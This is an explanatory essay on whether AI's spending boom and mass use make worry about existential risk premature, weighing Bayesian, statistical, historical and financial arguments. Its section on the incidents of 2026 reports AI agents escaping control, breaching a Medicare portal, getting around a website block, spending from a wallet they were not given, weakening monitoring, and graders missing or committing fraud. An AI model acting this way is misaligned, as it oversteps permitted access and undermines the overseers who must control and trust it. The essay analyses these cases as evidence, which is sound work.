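# Does AI's rapid growth in investment and everyday use make concern about existential risk premature?

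## What has grown, and what "premature" means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it for decades, mostly before the public had any AI to use. More than a billion people now use AI, and a few American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the infrastructure behind it. Some observers see this growth as a reason to set the fear aside, while others, including people who build the most advanced systems, have become more worried as the growth has continued.

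The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning in a 2002 paper. The term covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be the deadliest event in history, but it would not count if the survivors rebuilt civilisation. Mass unemployment or widespread fraud would not count either, however much misery they caused.

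Writers on the subject mostly discuss two routes to existential catastrophe. One is loss of control over misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding the behaviour they like rather than writing its aims line by line, so its aims may differ from the ones they had in mind. A capable system with the wrong aims would tend to resist correction, since being altered or switched off would prevent it from achieving them. Engineers notice and fix such faults in a weak system, but they might not get the chance with a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The other route is catastrophic misuse, in which the AI does what its user asks and the user wants mass death. The usual example is a small group that obtains from an AI system the expertise to make and spread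 an engineered pathogen.

### The size of the boom

The largest sums are in capital spending, the money companies put into data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. The biggest technology companies updated their 2026 plans when they announced third-quarter results at the end of October. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) used those earnings releases and calls to put the year's total at up to $828 billion for Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

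SpaceX is new to this group, and most counts leave it out. The blogger Charles Fitzgerald tracks the other four companies' own forecasts each quarter. The table combines his figures, from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), with Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure for SpaceX.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
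| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Four companies together | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |
| SpaceX | – | up to $88bn |

The four-company total is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Not all of this money goes to AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud-computing arm and the rest to its other businesses. The yearly totals are also still forecasts, and the four companies had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September. But their third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year before, and both Amazon and Google told investors to expect higher spending in 2027.

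This is expensive even for very rich companies. Fitzgerald calculates that the four firms' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Google alone has promised another $924 billion of purchases in future years.

Revenue at the two best-known AI developers has grown even faster, from a much smaller base. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made its accounts public because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Revenue for the quarter was $16.95 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according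 to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), so the company took in more between July and September than in the first half of the year. It also made a net loss of $23.3 billion in the quarter and has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. Growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and Anthropic slipped back into an operating loss.

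OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has put off any stock-market listing, and its figures reach the public through leaks. It told investors that third-quarter revenue had risen by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to an unnamed person cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's lead over OpenAI partly reflects different accounting. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI, in some of its partnerships, counts only its own share.

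User numbers are the least reliable of these totals. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, 凤凰网 reports, and they are a small minority of ChatGPT users. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and that month Alphabet reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app. Those two counts are a year old, and they can't be added together because many people use both products and a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses. They also don't measure how much people's work or lives depend on the tools.

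### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, during this expansion, a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reproduces part of the post and reports that it had 104 million views within a day.

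Similar resignations had happened before, but this one drew an unusual reply from inside the company. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger also gave his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade.

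News reports often left out the rest of what Hubinger said, which matters more here than the number. He rated the risk from today's models as low. According to *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年"灭绝人类"概率超10%*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, he fears a superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. He thinks nobody has yet found a way to align such a system, and he saw no clear sign that Anthropic was on course to find one. The 10% figure is somewhat ambiguous. The summary in Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, attaches the condition "without proper safeguards", while other reports give the figure with no condition. The difference matters because a 10% chance if nobody takes precautions is much less alarming than a 10% chance overall.

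Within days, the software engineer Jake Gold objected to the estimate in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). He argued that the public hears a percentage from an "alignment science lead" and takes it for an expert finding. But nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that the 10% is a judgement and not a measurement, and Hubinger had presented it as a personal view. However, the lack of a track record is just as much a problem for an estimate of one in a million, and a person who says that the risk is negligible is also making an estimate.

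Seven weeks later the same worry appeared in Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks these risks are, because companies have a legal incentive to list everything that could conceivably go wrong. But it makes it hard to claim that only outsiders hold this concern.

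### Too early for what?

Critics were calling concern about existential risk from AI premature before the current boom in AI investment and use. The best-known early version of this criticism comes from Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. At a technology conference in March 2015, Ng said that killer robots might exist in the far future, but that he did not work on preventing them for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

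The comparison works because Mars would fill up slowly. People would have to land there, settle, and multiply for generations, and at each stage they would see the crowding coming and have time to deal with it. Applying the comparison to AI assumes that AI's dangers would arrive just as slowly and visibly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected that assumption in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thought a closer parallel was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

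Ng's remark also combines several claims that people can hold separately. "Premature" may mean that it is too early to *believe* the risk is serious, because there is not yet enough evidence. It may also mean that it is too early to *prioritise* the risk by giving it money and attention ahead of other problems, or too early to *act* by adopting rules or other measures that change what AI developers do. Ng accepted that the risk was possible but saw no use in working on it yet, because he believed the danger was far off. His conclusion was therefore about priority and action.

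Someone can think it is too early to believe that AI poses a serious existential risk without thinking it is too early to prioritize or act on that risk. A statistician might agree with Gold that nobody can assign a probability to extinction by AI, and so think that belief premature. She may still want governments to put the question near the top of their research budgets, because a mistake would do so much harm. She may also want a law now that makes developers report dangerous incidents, because she would learn from those reports whether she was wrong.

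A health minister in a poor country could instead accept Hubinger's 10% and vote for an international agreement on safety testing, because voting takes almost no resources. But he would keep his staff and budget on malaria, which is killing children in his country this year and which his ministry knows how to fight. He would think it too early to prioritise AI risk, but not too early to believe in it or to take steps that require few resources.

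Another legislator thinks the danger is real and spends more time on it than on any other subject, but votes against every AI safety bill because nobody yet knows which rules would help. She reasons that if Anthropic's own head of alignment science has no solution for superintelligence, a parliament that writes a technical standard today may put the wrong one into law for years. She thinks it is too early to act, but rejects the other two claims.

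None of the three is confused, and evidence that should change one person's mind may not change the others'. A series of alarming laboratory results would be relevant to the statistician's beliefs but would do little to change the position of the legislator, who was already alarmed and is waiting for a remedy that works.

### The disputed inference

In 2015 the case for calm was that AI could do very little. The boom has taken away much of that ground, and it has supplied a new argument in its place, which runs roughly like this:

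1. More than a billion people use AI, and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.
2. No existential catastrophe has followed.
3. So concern about existential risk from AI is premature.

Both premises are true. Hubinger accepts them too, since he rates current models as low-risk, and he still rejects the conclusion. That is possible because the argument has a gap between its second and third lines. To close it, one has to add something like this: if AI were going to cause an existential catastrophe, then use on the present scale would already have caused one, or would at least have given clear warning of one. Someone whose fear concerns today's chatbots should find that premise troubling. Someone whose fear concerns a system that does not exist yet can ask why the behaviour of its predecessors should settle the matter. (There is also a quarrel over whether the warnings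 are in fact absent, given that developers have reported AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, breaking rules in real use.)

The conclusion must also specify what "premature" means. Even with the extra premise, the argument shows only that it is too early to believe the risk is serious. It gives the statistician no reason to cancel her research budget. Justifying neglect of a risk that one doubts requires a further argument about costs and stakes.

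Rapid growth in spending, revenue and use also doesn't show that the danger is great and close at hand, though some people infer that it does. Television and the smartphone spread to billions of people at great expense, and neither threatened human survival. Heavy investment doesn't guarantee a powerful product either, since investors can be wrong and a company can lose a fortune on data centres it doesn't need. The inference holds only if the money is buying systems with dangerous abilities, and those abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of controlling them. Coxon made this kind of complaint when he objected to what the companies were trying to build and to how little care he thought they were taking, and he could have objected to a much smaller industry for the same reasons.

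## The argument from everyday use without disaster

The premise that would close this gap is that a catastrophic technology would have caused its catastrophe by now, or at least given clear warning of one. This premise is stronger than worried researchers tend to admit. In the four years since ChatGPT's public release on 30 November 2022, people have asked chatbots to write software, check contracts, interpret rashes and advise them on divorces. This is a larger and more varied trial than any laboratory could have arranged. OpenAI's own researchers treat everyday use as a source of evidence. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, explains that testing before release can teach a developer only so much, and that some failures appear only across the full range of ways people use a model. In Sheahan's method, an AI model reads how users respond and works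 out what went wrong. If everyday use reveals faults, then years of heavy use without a disaster ought to lower anyone's estimate of how dangerous the product is.

People also keep using AI products, and someone who pays for one every month has had plenty of chances to notice any harm it does.

### Alarms that did not come true

In *The death of humanity*, an essay for Fortune, Messer (2026) also argues that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous, because the danger makes them important. Messer co-founded Collective[i], a company that sells AI software. He writes that from about 2013 to 2023, experts predicted AI would put truckers, radiologists and paralegals out of work, and proposed a universal basic income. The jobs did not go away, and Messer cites Anthropic's own economists among his evidence. In late 2023, he writes, the same people began warning about superintelligence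 and extinction instead. He says humanity will not end this year or next, or at all unless we decide we want it to.

Three days after Coxon's resignation, Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, made a different complaint in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026). He warns that people who blindly believe advocates of the extinction story will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. This is mainly a claim about which risks deserve priority, so a reader could accept it and still think the risk of extinction is real.

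Other writers extend the argument to earlier technologies. In *AI Will Save the World*, published by his firm a16z in 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He drew on the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings about such scares, including ones over bicycles and elevators. Andrew Ng, who made the Mars comparison, has praised the site and wondered whether today's statements about extinction will end up on it.

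Even the fear of total destruction has precedents. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates it to the years just after the First World War, when nearly every Western commentator suddenly worried that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Capelouto (2026), in *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, also goes back to 1919. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says one reason such stories spread is that frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, and companies and commentators have learned to profit from that.

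The history is weaker evidence than it seems, because a collection of needless scares leaves out the alarms that proved right. Andreessen himself grants that a panic does not mean there is nothing to be concerned about. The fear of 1919 also fits his argument poorly. The commentators were wrong about the weapons of their own day, none of which could destroy civilisation, but they were much closer to the truth about future weapons. By the mid-1950s, both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs.

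The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) also appeals to track records in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, but to defend concern about AI. He once thought that young researchers who worked on rogue AI were wasting their talent. He now argues that the people who called AI a con or a bubble have been wrong for over a decade, while those who worried about it have repeatedly been right. This is a fair reply to Messer about AI's progress. But neither group has a track record on existential catastrophe, since there has never been one, and someone who correctly predicted how capable AI would become may still be wrong about what it will do.

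### From missing job losses to missing extinction

Even if Messer is right about employment, his argument about extinction depends on his claim that the same people made both predictions. Some did, including Altman, who funded a study of basic income and later signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But the worry about extinction did not grow out of failed predictions about jobs. Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, Ng was already dismissing questions about killer robots in 2015, and the two best-known open letters on AI's dangers came out in March and May 2023, before the late-2023 turn that Messer describes.

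The two predictions also depend on different things. A hospital deciding whether to keep its radiologists has to consider costs, the law and what patients will accept. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how capable the most advanced systems become and whether their makers can control them. A hospital could therefore keep all its radiologists even if a laboratory lost control of a system. Steady employment would count against both predictions if it meant that AI was much weaker than expected, but researchers can test AI's capabilities directly instead of inferring them from employment.

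Messer's suspicion about motives has some force, since attention and importance are real rewards. But it also applies to the calm side, because companies that sell AI, including Messer's, do better when customers aren't afraid of it. Coxon, meanwhile, gave up a job to make his accusation. A motive is a good reason to check what someone says, but not to dismiss it without checking.

He assumes that humanity decides together when he writes "unless we decide we want it." But a small group could make that decision for everyone by misusing AI, or humans could lose control of AI without anyone making that decision.

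The choices of paying customers have a similar limit, because customers can judge whether a chatbot helps them with their work but not whether the developer's next model will accept correction. Many seem to use the product and fear it at the same time. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a chart dated 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, and based on about 2,300 survey responses. According to the chart, 64% of people thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The pollster, Blue Rose Research, is close to the Democratic Party, and one think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI, so the true figure may well be lower. But it would have to be far lower before anyone could treat a ChatGPT subscription as evidence of confidence in the technology's future.

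### What Bayes's rule makes of a clean record

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, can put a number on what the record is worth. In its odds form it takes a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The claim here is that the world is dangerous, meaning that AI will sooner or later cause an existential catastrophe if companies keep developing it as they do now. The evidence is four years of mass use without such a catastrophe. If the world is safe, this evidence has a probability of 1.

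Suppose someone put the risk at 10% in November 2022. If four years without disaster are 90% as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, her odds fall from 1:9 to 0.9:9, or 1:10, which is a probability of about 9.1%. If they are only 50% as likely, her odds fall to 0.5:9, or 1:18, which is about 5.3%. The same four years can therefore lower her estimate by less than a tenth or by nearly half, depending on how likely they would be in a dangerous world compared with a safe one.

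The size of the ratio depends on whether the danger would appear in present systems or only in more capable ones. Suppose that in a dangerous world there is a 20% chance that the systems of 2022 to 2026 were already capable of causing the catastrophe, and a 50% chance that, if they were, they would have caused it by now. Then 10% of dangerous worlds would already have met disaster and 90% would still have a clean record, which gives the first ratio. The second ratio requires believing that half of all dangerous worlds would have met disaster within four years of ChatGPT's release, which someone who feared the early chatbots might believe. Hubinger, who rates today's models as low-risk and fears a superintelligence, would put the ratio close to 100%, so the clean record should hardly change his view.

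A critic can fairly complain that a fear about future systems is very hard to refute, because everyday use of current systems without disaster doesn't count against it. By the same reasoning, though, people who hold this fear can't claim that ordinary chatbots have already proved them right. Other evidence can still count for or against the fear, such as whether tests find more or less misaligned behaviour as models improve.

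Applying the discount to an estimate made today would be a mistake. Hubinger already knew there had been no catastrophe when he gave his figure of more than 10% in September 2026, so cutting it for that reason would count the same evidence twice. Starting from zero because no such catastrophe has ever happened is also a mistake. Zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero, so no evidence could ever raise the estimate. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should dismiss long-range forecasts in which the forecasters have little confidence. That may be right, but dismissing a forecast leaves a person with no estimate, which is different from an estimate of zero.

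Extinction would leave nobody to record it, so people who look back will always find that it has not happened. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. The problem is smaller for disasters that leave survivors, such as an AI-assisted pandemic that killed millions of people. The absence of any such disaster since 2022 is therefore probably more informative than the absence of extinction.

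### What counts as one trial

Defenders of the clean record often reach for the sheer quantity of use. Statisticians have a standard way to turn a run of trials without a failure into an upper bound on the risk. They look for the highest risk per trial, *p*, at which a clean run of *n* trials would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If each of the four years counts as one trial, *p* is about 53% a year. This means that four years without a disaster, with no other information, can rule out only annual risks above 53%. It doesn't suggest that the risk is anywhere near that high. The result changes enormously with the unit counted, as the table shows. The numbers of releases and user-days (one person's use on one day) are round figures for illustration.

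| Unit of counting | Trials without catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the risk per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 4 | 53% |
| Major model release | 20 | 14% |
| User-day | 100 billion | 0.000000003% |

The last bound applies to one person's use on one day, so the bound on annual risk depends on the number of user-days in a year. If the 100 billion user-days were spread evenly over the four years, each year would have 25 billion. Multiplying the bound by 25 billion gives 0.75 expected catastrophes a year, or a 53% chance of at least one. This is the same bound the calculation started with, because splitting the same four years into smaller pieces adds no new evidence. Growth in use raises the bound on annual risk. If next year alone had as many user-days as the past four years combined, the same method could rule out only a risk above 95% for that year.

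Even the tiny figure for a single user-day is valid only if user-days are independent. They aren't, because when a developer releases a model, hundreds of millions of people get the same one, with the same hidden faults. If it behaves well for the first million users on ordinary tasks, the next million add little evidence. Some failures also appear only when many AI agents interact, so no number of separate conversations would reveal them. The number of independent trials is therefore probably closer to the number of major releases than to the number of user-days.

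The bound also assumes that future systems will resemble the ones that produced the record. If ten million cars have crossed a bridge safely, engineers can trust it to carry cars, but they would learn very little from another car crossing about whether it could carry a train.

Sceptics therefore need a separate argument about future systems, and Franzen offers one that does not rely on the record of everyday use. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If one attacked anyway, he thinks people could fight back with other tools, including equally powerful AIs on their side. He is much more afraid of people using AI to hurt other people, and he supports cooperation between companies and between governments on AI security.

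The first half of this argument is doubtful, because it is possible to understand what others value without caring about it, as swindlers do. The second half assumes that somebody will have aligned the defending AIs, a problem that Hubinger says nobody has solved for superintelligence. But Franzen's argument is at least about the right systems.

### The incidents of 2026

The argument from everyday use also depends on there being no clear warnings, which became harder to defend in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the incident and the technical reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published on it. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents, which listed 19 by 16 October, according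 to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The cases date from January to 6 October, with most in May or June.

One agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Another agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. The site blocked the first request, but the agent got around the block. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it works through a problem. A third agent made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given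 it. Its reasoning was at first that it could use the wallet because it had found the details in public. When the question of ethics came up again later, its reasoning was that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Later in October, OpenAI also described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring.

Anthropic has also reported such cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 cases, 21 from the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Most of the 24 probably come from real use.

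Many of the OpenAI cases happened where the public could not have seen them. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* that the six cases the company published on 16 September all occurred during training or evaluation. The count of user-days also leaves out incidents like these. A billion people can have uneventful conversations with an older chatbot while its unreleased successor, working on long tasks with internet access, breaks into a website.

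The obvious reply, which has considerable merit, is that OpenAI found these cases, published them and took precautions, and that little harm came of them. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". In Forlini's article, OpenAI said it had tightened security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved the way it grades behaviour, and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic. Nobody died in any of the incidents described here, and the agents were trying to finish a task, not to hurt anyone.

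### When near misses reassure and when they warn

A near miss is reassuring if a safeguard stopped the harm and people quickly understood what had happened, but it is a warning if the harm stayed small for some other reason. Before January 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets after several flights. The damage showed that the seals were not working as designed. But each of those shuttles had come home safely, so managers gradually came to regard the damage as acceptable and took the flights as proof of a safety margin. Then a seal failed on a cold morning and the *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

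OpenAI's cases have features of both kinds. The agents' written reasoning survived, so investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done and why. But detection was slow. Of the four cases OpenAI added in October, all from June, it learned of three only in August or September. The barrier on the government website failed. The damage was small largely because the agents' goals were small, such as getting a table of hospital statistics.

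The grading of the hospital-data task is more worrying than the download. OpenAI used another AI model to mark the agent's answers, and that model did not consistently flag the break-in as a problem. Such marks shape what a model does next. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued that successful cheating probably earned OpenAI's agents a reward in training. A scoring program that misses a cheat rewards it, which makes the same cheat more likely next time. In the case from 6 October, one of the graders itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. A safeguard that can fail in the same way as the system it checks gives less protection than an independent one.

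Most of the 19 cases date from May and June. The low count for the autumn may mean that the new precautions worked, or that the autumn's cases had not yet come to light, since OpenAI often took months to discover a case. The total is also hard to interpret because nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents carried out, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate, and a company that starts looking harder will find more cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) anticipated this difficulty and recommended what a report should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators who ask for them. The compilers of the 24-case list had the same difficulty because many public accounts held too little information to judge an incident properly.

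Bayes's rule can account for the incidents as well as the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that such incidents, in a period without a catastrophe, are one and a half times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Someone who had lowered their estimate from 10% to 9.1% would then raise it to about 13%, and someone who had lowered it to 5.3% would raise it to about 7.7%. A person who thinks every new technology has early problems, in safe and dangerous worlds alike, should use a factor close to one. OpenAI does not seem to hold that view. When it published the September cases, it wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

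### Four technologies that people adopted

If wide use and heavy investment were signs of safety, past technologies with both should have turned out well, and some did. Early electricity killed people in public. In October 1889, lineman John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street in front of a lunchtime crowd, and the city soon began to tear down dangerous overhead lines. Insurers and engineers wrote wiring codes, and fuses and earthing became standard. Aviation improved in a similar way. Two Comets, the first type of passenger jet in service, broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers designed later jets to avoid that failure.

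Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The car industry, which Messer praises for the jobs it created, depended on the fuel for half a century. There was an early warning here too, when several workers died in 1924 at plants that made the lead additive. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then examined drivers and garage workers for some months and found no good grounds for a ban, but added that longer experience and wider use might show otherwise. Lead from exhaust fumes turned out to damage children's brains at levels that no driver or parent could have noticed. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

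CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed even safer at first. They replaced refrigerants that could poison a household. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, the chemist who had also developed leaded petrol, inhaled a lungful and blew out a candle with it to show, correctly, that the gas was neither toxic nor flammable. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. By then people had used CFCs at home for more than fifty years and had learned nothing from that use about the gases' effect on the stratosphere.

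All four technologies were popular and well funded, so popularity and funding can't distinguish them. They differ in how the harm appeared. A plane crash or an electrocution happens suddenly, in one place and from a cause that investigators can trace, and it leaves most of the world intact to learn from it. Lead and CFCs did their damage slowly and long after the product was used, mostly to people who had not chosen it. Because users had nothing to report, wider use increased the harm without teaching anyone more about it.

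Many of AI's everyday faults can be found and corrected through use, as faults in aviation and electricity were. When a chatbot invents a legal case or an agent deletes the wrong files, somebody usually notices and complains, and the developer can fix the next version. Four years of use are good evidence that this process works, and anyone who expected such faults to add up to a catastrophe by now should have changed their mind.

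The two routes to existential catastrophe fit the pattern less well. An engineered pathogen would be as sudden and visible as a plane crash, but the harm would spread beyond the people first exposed. Loss of control over a far more capable system resembles the CFC case, because ordinary use tests a different property from the one that matters. A chatbot's good behaviour in 2026 is about as weak as evidence that such a system would stay under control as Midgley's candle demonstration was that CFCs would not damage the ozone layer. But thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's calculation and the agreement to cut CFC production, and the ozone layer could still recover. An AI system that resisted correction might leave much less time to act, and people might have no way to withdraw it.

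## What investment does and does not show about danger

Everyday use is mostly evidence about systems that people have already tried. Investment looks more promising as evidence, because investors have to think about systems that do not exist yet. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, the economist points out that stock prices reflect expectations 10 or 20 years ahead. So one might reason that people who risk their own money on AI must have concluded that it will not end the world.

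Investors only need to believe they will make a profit, so their investment doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Eyeglasses and cigarettes have both been profitable for a very long time, although cigarettes kill smokers.

### A good investment with a 10% chance of extinction

Suppose a project needs $1 trillion and has a 90% chance of paying back $3 trillion and a 10% chance of causing human extinction and paying back nothing. Its expected return is 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 times the investment. Without the extinction risk, the expected return would be 3 times the investment, and most funds would make the same decision in both cases. The project's success in attracting money is therefore almost no evidence about whether the risk exists.

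An investor who believes AI could cause human extinction may still have a financial reason to fund it. Suppose she would supply a ten-thousandth of a project's money, the project will go ahead without her, and it will triple her investment if people survive. Refusing makes her no safer, and if extinction comes, her savings will be worthless wherever she keeps them. Her choice therefore depends only on the futures in which people survive, and in those she gains by investing.

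An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is left out of its price. In this case, those people are nearly everyone alive. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths. Even at $1 million per life, far less than American regulators use, that is an expected loss of $800 trillion, against an expected profit of $1.7 trillion. Investors who count only their own money would expect a profit as long as the chance of extinction is below two-thirds. A society that valued each life at $1 million would reject the project if the chance were above 0.025%, or one in 4,000. If the project were worth $30 trillion to the public instead of $3 trillion, that limit would rise only to about 0.4%.

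The victims of most externalities can eventually make the responsible company pay. People who live near a polluting factory can sue it, and its insurer can raise the premium. After human extinction there would be no courts or insurers, so investors will bear the cost only if a government imposes it beforehand.

### Why nobody can collect on a bet on extinction

Even a market for bets on extinction would not show what investors believe about the risk. A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, who would be dead when it paid, so its price would stay near zero even if every trader expected extinction.

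A bet on whether AI will end the world works only if the skeptic pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted the danger, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. In effect, Caplan lent him the money at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

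Anyone who expects the world to end soon has a reason to borrow, because they don't expect to have to repay the debt. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the extreme example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and who otherwise expects the same income as now. If she can borrow $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average. She would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%. The world's loan markets are enormous, so interest rates might show how many people think this way.

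### The interest-rate argument

Chow and his co-authors made this argument in a forum post in January 2023 and turned it into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that November. It concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. A standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule, links this rate to people's reasons for saving:

r = ρ + δ + σg

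Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (how much people prefer having things now rather than later), *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, and *σ* is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to large swings. Chow and his co-authors include *δ* in *ρ*, but writing it separately makes its role easier to see.

People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today. Either expectation reduces lending, so borrowers have to offer more interest. With *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stays at 2% and the yearly chance of extinction is 10%, the rate is 13%.

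Interest rates should rise whether people hope for growth or fear extinction. Share prices are harder to interpret because hopes of growth may push them up while fear of extinction pushes them down. A high share price could therefore reflect great optimism or a mixture of hope and fear.

The evidence that people behave this way is stronger for growth than for extinction. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Nobody can observe changes in the risk of extinction, so they looked at individuals whose own life expectancy had changed. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points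 less likely to finish college.

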